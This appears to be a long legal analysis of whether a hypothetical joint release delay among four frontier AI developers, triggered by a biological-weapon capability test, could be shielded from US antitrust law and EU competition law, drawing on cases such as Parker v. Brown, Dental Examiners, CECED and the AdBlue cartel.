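Under the state-action doctrine, federal antitrust law does not reach conduct that a state has clearly authorized and actively supervises. The doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California program that kept raisins off the market. Growers could sell only 30 percent of their 1940 crop through ordinary channels and had to deliver the rest to a committee, which controlled its sale to keep prices up. The growers would have plainly violated the Sherman Act if they had arranged this among themselves. The Supreme Court upheld the program because it found no sign that Congress had meant the Act to override a state's own policies.

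State officials had done more than endorse the growers' proposals. A commission appointed by the governor had to approve them after public hearings. The Court warned that a state can't create immunity just by authorizing companies to break the law or by declaring their conduct lawful.

In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court turned that warning into two conditions for immunity. The restraint must be "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed as state policy," and the state must actively supervise it. California law then required wine wholesalers to charge the prices producers set. The state charged Midcal, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the set price. California had stated its policy clearly enough, but it enforced the producers' prices without reviewing whether they were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy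 cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing and refused immunity.

### A general power is not an authorization

The first condition is strict. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), a public hospital authority in Albany, Georgia, arranged to buy the only rival hospital in town. Georgia law gave such authorities the power to acquire hospitals, and the authority argued that this covered acquisitions that reduced competition. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because Georgia had given the authority the ordinary powers of a corporation, which it could use without suppressing competition.

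But a state doesn't have to compel the companies to cooperate. In *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985), the Court gave immunity to trucking companies that proposed joint rates to state regulators, even though the states let any company propose its own rates instead. So a state could leave each AI developer free to join a pact or stay out.

### Supervision has to take place

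Companies more often fail the second condition, and can do so through no fault of their own. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), title insurers jointly set fees for searching property records and filed them with state regulators. The fees took effect unless the regulators objected. In Wisconsin and Montana, officials at most checked the arithmetic on some filings and did not check others at all. One request for more information went unanswered for seven years while the fees stayed in force. The Court held that regulators who could have stepped in but never made a decision had not supervised the fees.

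The problem is worse when competitors do the supervising. Practicing dentists elected by other dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. When people without dental licenses began whitening teeth, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the newcomers' low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, and they did.

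In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practicing members of the profession it regulates, like a private group, needs active state supervision to be immune from antitrust law, even if state law calls it a state agency. The Court reasoned that professional standards can blend with commercial motives in ways that even the people involved find hard to notice, and it didn't accuse the dentists of bad faith. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued in its brief that state-action immunity protects only conduct that "disinterested public officials" approve.

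The dental case sets out what supervision requires:

- The supervisor reviews the substance of the decision as well as the procedure.
- The supervisor has the power to veto or change it.
- The supervisor actually makes a decision.
- The supervisor does not compete in the market.

The last requirement is awkward for AI because many of the people who understand dangerous capabilities work for the developers or own shares in them. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the majority had not explained who counts as an active market participant. A state could probably hire a former Anthropic researcher to run the review, but would be wise to make them sell any shares first. Current employees could advise, as long as somebody independent made the decision.

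### SB 53 and the RAISE Act address one company at a time

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but even that rule would have applied to each company separately.

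Neither law authorizes rivals to agree on a delay. The best argument that SB 53 does so rests on its requirement that each framework explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices," since developers can hardly reach a consensus without talking to each other. But they can agree on how to run a test without agreeing to keep products off the market, and after *Phoebe Putney* a court would probably not read that phrase as permission for a joint delay.

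SB 53 would also fail the supervision condition. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If A, B, C and D each wrote the pact's six-month delay into their frameworks, California could punish D for releasing a failed model early, which would give the pact some of the force the companies want. But no state official would have decided whether six months was sensible or whether the model should have failed. The state would be enforcing terms that competitors had chosen, as it did with wine prices.

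### What a state would have to enact

A state that wanted to protect the pact would need a statute with roughly these provisions:

1. The legislature declares that it wants coordinated delay to replace competition over release dates when a model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. Developers may agree with one another on such a delay, but only on terms that a named state agency has approved after a public hearing.
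3. The agency's decision-makers have no job with a developer and no financial interest in one.
4. The agency issues a written decision each time a model fails, and it can shorten, change or end the delay.
5. No approval takes effect merely because the agency has stayed silent.
6. The state's own antitrust law doesn't apply to approved conduct.

The pact gives several important decisions to the companies or their tester. The agency would have to take responsibility for all of them:

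| Decision | Who makes it under the pact | What the agency would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures and where the threshold lies | The four companies | Approve or rewrite both |
| Whether a model has failed | The outside tester | Examine the evidence and reach its own conclusion |
| How long the delay lasts | The contract, up to six months | Decide whether the delay still serves state policy |
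| Whether the safeguards pass the second test | The outside tester | Confirm or overrule the result |

Most of the cost would come from the second and fourth rows. The agency would need scientists who can quickly judge whether an AI system really helps someone make a pathogen. If the agency ruled three weeks after D's model failed, a customer could argue that the companies had carried out an unsupervised agreement in the meantime. A provisional decision on the same day would reduce that risk.

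The companies would also depend on the agency to keep doing its job. If the legislature cut its budget and officials began signing whatever the tester sent them without reviewing it, the four could lose their immunity without breaking any rule themselves. Customers could then sue them for treble damages over the delays.

A simpler alternative is for the state to order the delay itself, since companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this in *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), when it rejected landlords' argument that a city's rent control ordinance amounted to price fixing. If California set the threshold and the length of the delay, the four developers would have nothing to agree on. The wine law, by contrast, violated antitrust law because it let private companies set the price.

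### Customers in other states

An AI developer sells the same model across the country, so a delay approved by California would also affect a hospital in Texas. The raisin case helps the developers because the Court found no violation of the Sherman Act or of the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce, even though more than 90 percent of California's raisins left the state.

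However, federal officials had supported the raisin program, including with federal loans. A court might be less tolerant of a state program that federal officials opposed. In 2003, an FTC staff task force recommended that judges pay more attention to programs whose costs fall overwhelmingly on people in other states. The California program would fit that description fairly well, because the Texas hospital would pay part of the cost but has no vote in California. But unlike people who paid more for raisins, the hospital would also share in the protection from an epidemic.

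State-action immunity also covers only federal antitrust law. California can change its own antitrust statute but not New York's, so New York's attorney general could still sue under New York law over harm to New Yorkers. The developers could ask several large states to pass matching statutes, but each state would have to supervise the pact or find a lawful way to share supervision with the others.

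### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

A state statute offers no protection if federal law overrides, or preempts, it. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute that generally preempts state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's attempts to override state laws without such a statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law.

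An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. But Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on the challenges to it. A statute that helped AI companies slow down together would be an obvious target, and the companies would have to wait for the outcome or risk relying on a law that might not last.

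Congress could override state AI laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper thought the bill could override three state laws on frontier developers.

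The same representatives introduced a narrower bill on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

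A statute that only permitted developers to make a pact would impose no obligation, so it might survive. But the bill's definition of auditing includes any requirement that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. The state-action doctrine practically requires such approvals, so the more closely a state supervised the pact, the more its supervision would resemble what the bill forbids. The state could reply that the developers had volunteered, although D might no longer consider its participation voluntary once its model had failed.

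The wording may change. Democrats take control of the House in January, and in November Trahan's office proposed a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. If that proposal became law, a judge would have to decide whether a state law letting competitors delay their products together counts as more protective.

### When a federal official asks for a pause

AI companies that agree to slow down because a cabinet secretary asked them to may still be liable under antitrust law. In the 1930s, major oil companies coordinated purchases of surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the program and encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld criminal convictions and said that officials who "winked at" the program could not have made it immune. Congress had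 provided a formal way to get immunity under the industrial recovery law of the time, and the companies hadn't used it.

The four developers would be in much the same position if they did not use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, and a judge would ask why they had relied on a government request made by phone instead.

The president also cannot simply grant the "narrow waiver" that Amodei asked for, because customers and states would keep their right to sue, just as they would after a favorable letter from the Justice Department. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), for example, the FTC had settled its objections to a merger of two supermarket chains and allowed it on conditions. California sued the next day, and the Supreme Court held that a court could order the company to break up the merged business.

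A federal request could still help the companies as evidence that they acted independently. Suppose the officials who run the government's voluntary model reviews separately ask A and D to hold back a model, and each does so without knowing what the other will do. The request explains why the companies acted alike, so a customer would struggle to prove that they had agreed with each other. If an official instead tells D that A, B and C will wait as long as D does, the official has conveyed an offer from three competitors to a fourth. D's acceptance could complete an unlawful agreement even if the companies never met.

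The FRONTIER Act would leave less room for informal pressure. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through a formal emergency order from the commerce secretary. Such an order would cover only the developer it named and would not protect a wider pact among several companies.

### When regulation displaces antitrust law without saying so

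Courts occasionally find that Congress has displaced antitrust law by implication, because another federal regime couldn't work alongside it. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten leading investment banks of conspiring over sales of newly listed technology shares. They said the banks had made buyers promise to purchase more shares later at higher prices, or to pay inflated commissions. The Supreme Court dismissed the antitrust case for four reasons:

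- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had legal authority to supervise the conduct.
- It actively used that authority.
- Antitrust courts might set rules that conflicted with the SEC's.
- The conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

The banks won even though the SEC disapproved of some of the conduct the investors alleged. The Court worried that juries would misjudge the fine line between forbidden conduct and the cooperation that banks need to sell new shares, and that banks would give up lawful cooperation to be safe.

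AI developers could make the same complaint about legitimate safety work, but they can't meet the first condition because no federal agency has general authority over when companies release AI models, and a voluntary review program doesn't create that authority. Courts also find implied exemptions only when antitrust law and the regulatory scheme are clearly incompatible.

The FRONTIER Act would improve the argument only slightly. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, and an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. But each company could meet these duties alone. If a court ruled that the four developers' pact violated antitrust law, each of them could still obey the regulator, so the Act and antitrust law would not conflict. The companies would have a better case if Congress gave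 an agency power to approve joint delays and the agency approved theirs.

### Asking for a law and acting as though it had passed

Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which is unusually broad, the four may lobby together for protection. In *Noerr*, railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public against long-distance trucking, partly through groups that only appeared to be independent. The railroads helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court protected the campaign, even though it was deceptive, because officials need to hear what people want and people have a right to tell them. In *Pennington*, it applied the same rule to a union and large coal companies that had lobbied the labor secretary for a higher minimum wage, allegedly to drive out smaller mines.

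So even if C and D wanted an exemption mainly because it would delay the models of A and B, they could ask Congress or a state legislature for one. They would lose protection if the request were a sham. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), truckers allegedly opposed their rivals' license applications, with or without grounds, to wear the rivals down. A serious proposal for a statute would not be a sham of that kind.

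*Noerr*'s protection depends on the audience, however. The steel makers in the plastic tubing case, who had packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, argued that they were really trying to influence the many governments that adopt its code. The Supreme Court refused to treat a private association as a legislature. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning would also be private, so *Noerr* probably wouldn't protect what they say to each other there, even if states later copied its standards.

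Developers might also consider pausing together until Congress acts, to show that they are serious. The Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their very low fees. Many officials sympathized, and the city gave in within weeks. The lawyers argued that they were only seeking a change in the law, but the Court condemned the boycott under the per se rule because the restraint came from their own agreement and had begun before the city changed anything.

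A, B, C and D can therefore draft a bill together, submit their unsigned pact to a legislature as an example and testify side by side. None of this requires them to discuss when their next models are due, and a plaintiff could use such a conversation against them. Until a statute takes effect and the agency approves the pact, each company has to set its own release dates.

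## Meeting the European Union's conditions for exemption

Even if Congress exempted the pact, the European Commission could still fine A, B, C and D under Article 101(1), unless the pact met the four conditions of Article 101(3). European law gives the developers one advantage, because it counts some benefits to the public that an American court would ignore. But they have to prove those benefits, and they usually have to judge for themselves whether their proof is good enough.

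### Why an American exemption stops at the border

The American exporters in *Wood Pulp* (1988) had discussed prices through an association that a US statute exempted from antitrust law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found no conflict between US and EU law, because the statute allowed the association but didn't require it. The exporters could have obeyed both by setting prices separately. An agreement approved under the Defense Production Act would put the four developers in the same position, because joining would be voluntary.

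Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI developers under European law. They expect the Commission to have jurisdiction over most agreements between large developers, even American ones, because the market is global and the companies have European subsidiaries. The four couldn't solve this by leaving Europe out of the pact, because if A published the weights of a dangerous model only for Europeans, people elsewhere would soon have copies.

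The prohibition also extends beyond signed contracts to "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. An agreement can breach it even if nobody carries it out, so the pact would be at risk from the day of signing, before any model had failed. Hua and Belfield make this point about the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a rival and assist it. They advise a company that wants to make such a promise to do so alone, without trying to persuade its competitors to follow. Amodei's public appeal in September came close to what they warn against.

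They expect complaints from rivals, perhaps from one that took part in the early talks and later fell behind. A or B could be that rival if it came to regret the bargain. The Commission could then order the companies to end the pact and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until they did. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €5 million a day, on top of any fine for the agreement itself.

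Customers could sue in national courts, but they could recover only their actual loss plus interest. The pact would also be void, so the other three couldn't enforce D's promise in a European court if D failed the test and released its model anyway.

### How washing machines met the four conditions

Companies that rely on Article 101(3) must show all of the following:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
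2. Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The companies can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The best precedent for the developers is *CECED*, named after the European association of appliance makers. In October 1997 the association notified the Commission of an agreement to stop making or importing the least efficient washing machines. European labels graded machines from A to G by how much electricity they used per kilogram of laundry. The agreement removed most machines in grades D to G, which made up about 10 or 11 percent of sales. According to vLex, nearly all European manufacturers and importers took part.

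Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) reported the approval in February 2000, although the official text, the European Commission's *2000/475/EC* (2000), is dated January 1999. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because customers would lose some of the cheapest machines. It then counted the benefits in two ways.

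Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often they did laundry and what they paid for power. The Commission valued the damage from carbon dioxide at €41 to €61 a ton, added other pollutants, and estimated that the benefits to society from cleaner air were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It wrote that these benefits would have given consumers a fair share even if buyers had saved nothing.

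The Commission also concluded that information campaigns, eco-labels or a general target for the industry would have achieved less, and that manufacturers would still compete on price, brand and performance. It exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. It later closed its examination of similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters after concluding, as European Sources Online reported, that the benefits outweighed the restrictions.

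In a 2004 summary, CECED listed the washing machine deal among its "unilateral industrial commitments." That label hadn't kept the deal outside Article 101(1), and it wouldn't help four developers who published matching promises they had negotiated together.

### The pact under the same conditions

The developers should be able to describe safety as a benefit. The Commission accepted cleaner air as one in *CECED*, and a broad range of benefits counts under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, known as the horizontal guidelines. Proving the benefit is harder because, according to Hua and Belfield, companies must show what it is, how the agreement causes it, how large and likely it is, and when it will arrive. The tester's report would show that a model was dangerous, but the companies would also have to show that withholding it makes anyone safer, which depends on what other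 models are available.

A plan by Dutch energy companies to jointly close five old coal power plants failed on this point in 2013. The competition authority estimated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers about €75 million a year, while the environmental benefits were worth only about €30 million. The benefits were low partly because others in Europe could use the plants' unused carbon dioxide permits to pollute more. The pact has the same weakness if a developer outside it is about to release an equally capable model, or if an older model that anyone can download already gives a terrorist similar help.

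*CECED* now looks generous on whether consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Under the 2023 guidelines, companies can count a benefit to society only so far as it reaches consumers in the market they have restricted. They must show that those consumers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. But if clothing companies agree to use cotton that needs less water, the benefit may go to people who live near the fields and don't buy the clothes.

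An epidemic would affect subscribers and non-subscribers alike, so the developers could easily show an overlap. The amount they could count would still be smaller. Suppose, in an invented example, that one six-month delay costs European customers €40 million and that an engineered epidemic would cost Europe €400 billion. Let *p* be the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of the epidemic. If the Commission counts the benefit to everyone, the delay pays for itself when

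*p* × €400 billion ≥ €40 million

which means that *p* must be at least 1 in 10,000. If the customers make up a fifth of the population and would suffer a fifth of the loss, the Commission would count only €80 billion, and *p* would have to be at least 1 in 2,000.

Nobody knows how to measure *p*, so either figure could be hard to prove, however modest it may sound. A tester can observe how far a novice gets through the steps of making a pathogen with a model's help. Turning that into a probability requires guesses about who would try and whether they would have succeeded without the model. The European courts expect "convincing arguments and evidence". The washing machine makers could measure electricity use, but the developers could lose for lack of data.

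To show that the pact is indispensable, the companies would have to explain why none of them could have achieved the same safety alone. The July 2026 statement about competitive pressure would help them. They would have a harder time justifying the six-month limit and the lack of any access for vetted hospitals, both of which an American attorney general would also question.

Existing law makes this condition harder to meet. Under the guidelines, companies generally can't call an agreement indispensable if it only helps them do what the law already requires of each of them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei asks for became law in Europe in August 2025, when parts of the EU's AI Act took effect. The four companies would have to identify what their pact adds to existing legal requirements.

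*CECED* suggests that the pact could meet the condition that competition survive, since the Commission exempted an agreement that covered almost the whole industry. The pact likewise leaves the developers free to compete on price and service, and to offer any model that passes the test. But the Commission might treat models that customers can run on their own machines as a separate market. If A and B were both withholding their newest models, little new competition would remain in that market, and benefits to C and D's customers couldn't make up for the hospitals' loss.

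Hua and Belfield recommend cooperation broad enough to dampen a race but narrow enough to leave sufficient competition. This is difficult with only four leading developers, because the pact works only if nearly all of them join.

### Car makers who agreed not to clean too well

The Commission took a very different view of an agreement among German car makers. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. With a larger tank, a car can clean its exhaust more thoroughly or travel farther between refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group's brands held technical meetings at which they agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and exchanged sensitive information. Each learned from this that the others wouldn't compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. The US government had accused American car makers of similar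 collusion over smog devices in the 1960s.

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission condemned the companies for limiting technical development, which Article 101(1) lists as an example of a forbidden agreement. They hadn't fixed prices or divided up customers. The Commission reduced the fines by an extra 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel only for limiting technical development.

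The Commission also told the car makers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank and joint work on dosing software. The developers' joint work on tests is similar.

The pact as a whole resembles *CECED* more than the car emissions case. In *CECED*, washing machine makers reduced pollution by agreeing on a minimum standard above what the law required, which they remained free to exceed. The car makers agreed to do no more than the law required, so their agreement allowed more pollution. Like the washing machine makers, the companies in the pact hold back products to protect outsiders.

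However, the washing machine makers gave up their worst products, which were already disappearing from the market, while A would be withholding what might be its best. Owners of efficient washing machines also got their money back, which a subscriber waiting for a delayed model cannot expect.

Careless drafting could make the pact more like the car makers' agreement. If the four companies understood six months as the longest anyone would wait, or the second test as the most anyone would spend on safeguards, they would be agreeing not to compete on safety. The contract should state that each company may wait longer, adopt a stricter threshold and advertise that it has done so. The advertising clause matters because in 2025 the Commission fined car makers and their trade association about €458 million for a recycling cartel that included an agreement not to promote how recyclable their cars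 were.

A general limit on the speed of AI progress, which Amodei proposed as his second step, would be much closer to the car emissions case because it would restrict technical development directly, even for models that no test had found dangerous. The developers could answer that, unlike the car makers, they would be holding back a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it. This difference is important, but the Commission would probably consider it only under Article 101(3).

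The Court of Justice took that approach in *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008). Ireland's ten main beef processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by 25 percent, with the companies that stayed in business paying those that left. They said they were rescuing an industry with too many plants. The Court held that the agreement had the object of restricting competition even if it also had other aims, and that its merits could be considered only in deciding whether to exempt it.

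If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the Commission doesn't have to prove that it harmed anyone. The parties can still try to justify it, unlike American companies caught by the per se rule. Hua and Belfield consider that defense difficult but theoretically possible.

### What the 2023 guidelines offer

Under the guidelines, a technical standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. A, B, C and D could write their biological test this way, but their promise to withhold a model that fails it wouldn't qualify, because the promise is binding.

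The chapter on sustainability agreements allows binding promises. It contains a "soft" safe harbor, meaning that an agreement is unlikely to raise concerns if it meets these conditions:

- Any interested competitor can take part in a transparent procedure.
- Companies that don't want to take part don't have to adopt the standard.
- Participants can accept binding requirements, but remain free to go beyond them.
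- They exchange only the sensitive information that the standard genuinely requires.
- Companies that stayed out can still use the standard without discrimination.
- Either the standard doesn't significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share is no more than 20 percent.

AI safety might qualify as a sustainability goal. The guidelines define sustainability to include social as well as environmental goals, such as human rights, resilient infrastructure and healthy food. Preventing an epidemic fits that definition at least as well as healthy food does, but the guidelines don't mention AI safety, and the developers would be making a new argument.

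With some redrafting, the pact could meet all the safe harbor's conditions except the last, because the four companies hold most of the market and their delays can raise prices and leave customers with older models. Missing the safe harbor doesn't make the pact illegal, but it would then have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

Under the chapter, the Commission also has to examine an agreement's actual effects if companies show that their main aim really is sustainability and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by its nature. The developers would want that examination because it also keeps another argument available to them.

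### When a public aim takes an agreement outside the prohibition

*Wouters* (2002) concerned a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice accepted that the rule limited competition but found no breach of Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for lawyers to practice properly. The bar therefore didn't need an exemption. Hua and Belfield mention the case as an alternative to Article 101(3) but caution that the rule had a public-law character that a promise between AI companies would lack.

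*Meca-Medina* (2006) extended the reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for the steroid nandrolone challenged the anti-doping rules under which they were banned. The Court held that such rules can be justified because fair sport requires them, provided they go no further than necessary. It found that the swimmers hadn't shown that the threshold for a positive test was excessive. The developers' pact also depends on a private test with a threshold fixed in advance.

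The Court was less receptive when an industry used safety to defend its prices. In *API* (2014), an Italian body made up mainly of road transport industry representatives had set minimum rates for trucking, supposedly because underpaid drivers are dangerous. The American engineers had lost because the Supreme Court wouldn't consider their safety argument, but the Court of Justice did consider this one. It agreed that road safety was a legitimate aim but found that the minimum rates went beyond what safety required. Vehicle inspections and limits on working hours would protect the public more directly.

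In December 2023 the Court narrowed the *Wouters* argument considerably, holding in *European Superleague* and two other sports cases that a legitimate aim can't take an agreement outside Article 101(1) if the agreement has the object of restricting competition. Such an agreement is lawful only if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). A month later the Court applied the same rule to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar, despite the bar's professional role.

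The four developers can therefore use *Wouters* only if they first persuade a court that their pact isn't a restriction by object. They probably can't do so if the pact is a plain contract between competitors to withhold products. They would have better prospects if an independent standards body adopted the rule after open consultation and applied it to every developer on the same terms. Even then, they would be asking the Court to treat a new industry body like a bar association or an Olympic committee.

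### The United Kingdom

British law has a nearly identical rule, the Chapter I prohibition, and an exemption with the same four elements. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it, so a pact that affected both markets could lead to two investigations. Hua and Belfield explain that British courts now have to avoid inconsistency only with European case law from before Brexit. They could therefore keep the broader version of *Wouters* that the Court of Justice narrowed in 2023. The CMA's 2023 guidance on green agreements also resembles *CECED*, since it lets companies that fight climate change count benefits to all UK consumers, but this concession doesn't extend to AI safety. The two authorities may become less likely to disagree, because they have signed an agreement to cooperate more closely (Ribera 2026, *Opening remarks by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera at the signing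 ceremony*).

### Asking Brussels for an answer

The washing machine makers knew whether their agreement was lawful because companies could then notify the European Commission of an agreement and wait for a decision. A Commission table of cases closed in 1999 includes many that ended in an individual exemption or a finding that no exemption was necessary. Regulation 1/2003 abolished this system in May 2004. An agreement that meets the four conditions is now lawful without any decision, and one that doesn't is unlawful from the start. Constantin's conclusion that Europe has no waiver to grant is true of the old exemptions, but the Commission still has two ways to help.

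The European Commission can issue a guidance letter on a new or unresolved question. It did so in 2025 for a plan by port operators to buy electric equipment together, and a joint AI safety pact raises a question at least as new. A guidance letter doesn't bind national courts or competition authorities, so it has similar value to a business review letter from the US Justice Department.

The Commission can also make a finding of inapplicability, a formal decision that Article 101 doesn't apply to an agreement. This would be much better for developers, because national courts and authorities couldn't rule against it. But the Commission makes these findings only on its own initiative and when the EU's public interest requires it, and it made none in the regulation's first twenty years. The European Commission's *Newsroom* describes a revision of the regulation, partly to keep up with digital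 markets, so developers could ask for a procedure that lets companies apply for a finding.

Europe's leaders gave mixed signals in September 2026. On September 16, four days after Amodei's essay, Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the Commission's president supported the general idea. The next day Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told a conference in New York that one of her main priorities was to stop big technology companies from extending their past dominance into AI. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* indicates that she thinks competition protects against AI's dangers, which is almost the reverse of the developers' argument. In June, according to MLex, she had warned that "mega-powerful companies" were using AI to entrench their influence.

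Ribera's department would handle a request from the four developers, so her view matters more to them than von der Leyen's. They would have the best chance if they asked before signing and had already dealt with the six-month limit and the hospitals' access. They should also bring an estimate of *p* from someone they don't pay.

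## Claiming that European law compelled the restraint

A, B, C and D would not need an exemption if the law had left them no choice about holding back their models. Under the state compulsion defense, a company that does only what a binding law requires hasn't infringed Article 101, because the article applies to what companies decide for themselves. The EU's AI Act already makes each developer reduce the risks of its most capable models, but no company has to make a deal with its rivals to comply.

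### How Italy's match makers lost their excuse

The defense comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), which arose from a British bookmaker's complaint that French law gave an association of horse racing companies exclusive rights over a form of betting. The court explained that companies escape the competition rules if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or removes every possibility of competing, but not if the law leaves them room to restrict competition by their own decisions.

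The Court of Justice's *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003) shows how little freedom a law has to leave companies to defeat their claim that it compelled their conduct. In 1923 Italy put its match manufacturers into a compulsory consortium with a monopoly. The finance ministry set the price of matches, and a committee divided production among the members. In 1998 the Italian competition authority opened an investigation after a German manufacturer complained of difficulty distributing its matches in Italy. The authority sorted the consortium's conduct into what the law required, what the law made easier, and what the companies had done on their own initiative.

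The consortium argued that a fixed price and production quotas left its members nothing to compete over. The Court left the final decision to an Italian court but gave several reasons for doubt:

- Companies can compete on things other than price.
- The law required quotas but did not say how to divide them.
- Manufacturers held four of the committee's five seats and could outvote the official who chaired it.
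- According to the Italian authority, a different committee, made up entirely of consortium members, actually divided the production, and companies regularly swapped quotas in ways the law didn't provide for.

If a law only encourages companies to restrict competition, they remain liable, although the authority should consider the encouragement when it sets the fine. So if a European official urged A, B, C and D to sign their pact, they would still have broken the law but might pay a smaller fine.

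### When the national law is itself unlawful

An EU country can't shield AI developers from competition law the way California shielded its raisin growers, because the EU treaties forbid member states to require or encourage agreements that violate Article 101. The treaties also forbid them to let private companies make economic decisions that the state should make itself.

Suppose France nevertheless passed a law requiring the four developers to sign their pact. The French competition authority would have to disregard the law and could find that the pact infringed Article 101. It could not punish the companies for having obeyed the law, because the Court of Justice held that such a law shields them from "all the consequences" of an infringement until the authority decides to disregard it. This protection applies against "other economic operators" as well as public authorities, so it should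 also defeat a damages claim by a rival or a business customer. John Temple Lang, in a 2004 article summarized by European Sources Online, concluded that companies have no duty to disobey such a law before someone has held it contrary to EU law. Once the authority's decision became final, the companies would have to stop, and the authority could fine them if they continued.

If the French law only permitted the pact, the authority could fine them for the earlier period too.

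Both judgments concerned national laws, so they don't settle what happens when the duty comes from the EU itself. The same reasoning ought to apply, because a company with no choice hasn't decided anything, whoever imposed the duty. An EU duty might even be safer to rely on, because a national authority can't disregard an EU regulation that it thinks conflicts with the treaties. Only the EU's own courts can strike down a regulation, and companies have to obey it until they do.

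It would be harder to persuade a judge that an EU regulation required rivals to restrict competition together. EU legislation has to comply with the treaties, so a judge would prefer any reasonable reading that avoided a conflict with them. A passage about banned AI practices in the AI Act's preamble also says that the Act should not affect practices that competition law prohibits.

### What the AI Act requires of each developer

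The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk, though this threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Frontier models are the most likely to qualify. The Act relaxes some rules for developers that publish their models' weights, but not if the models have systemic risk, so A and B would have the same duties as C and D.

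Article 55, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, lists four:

- Evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

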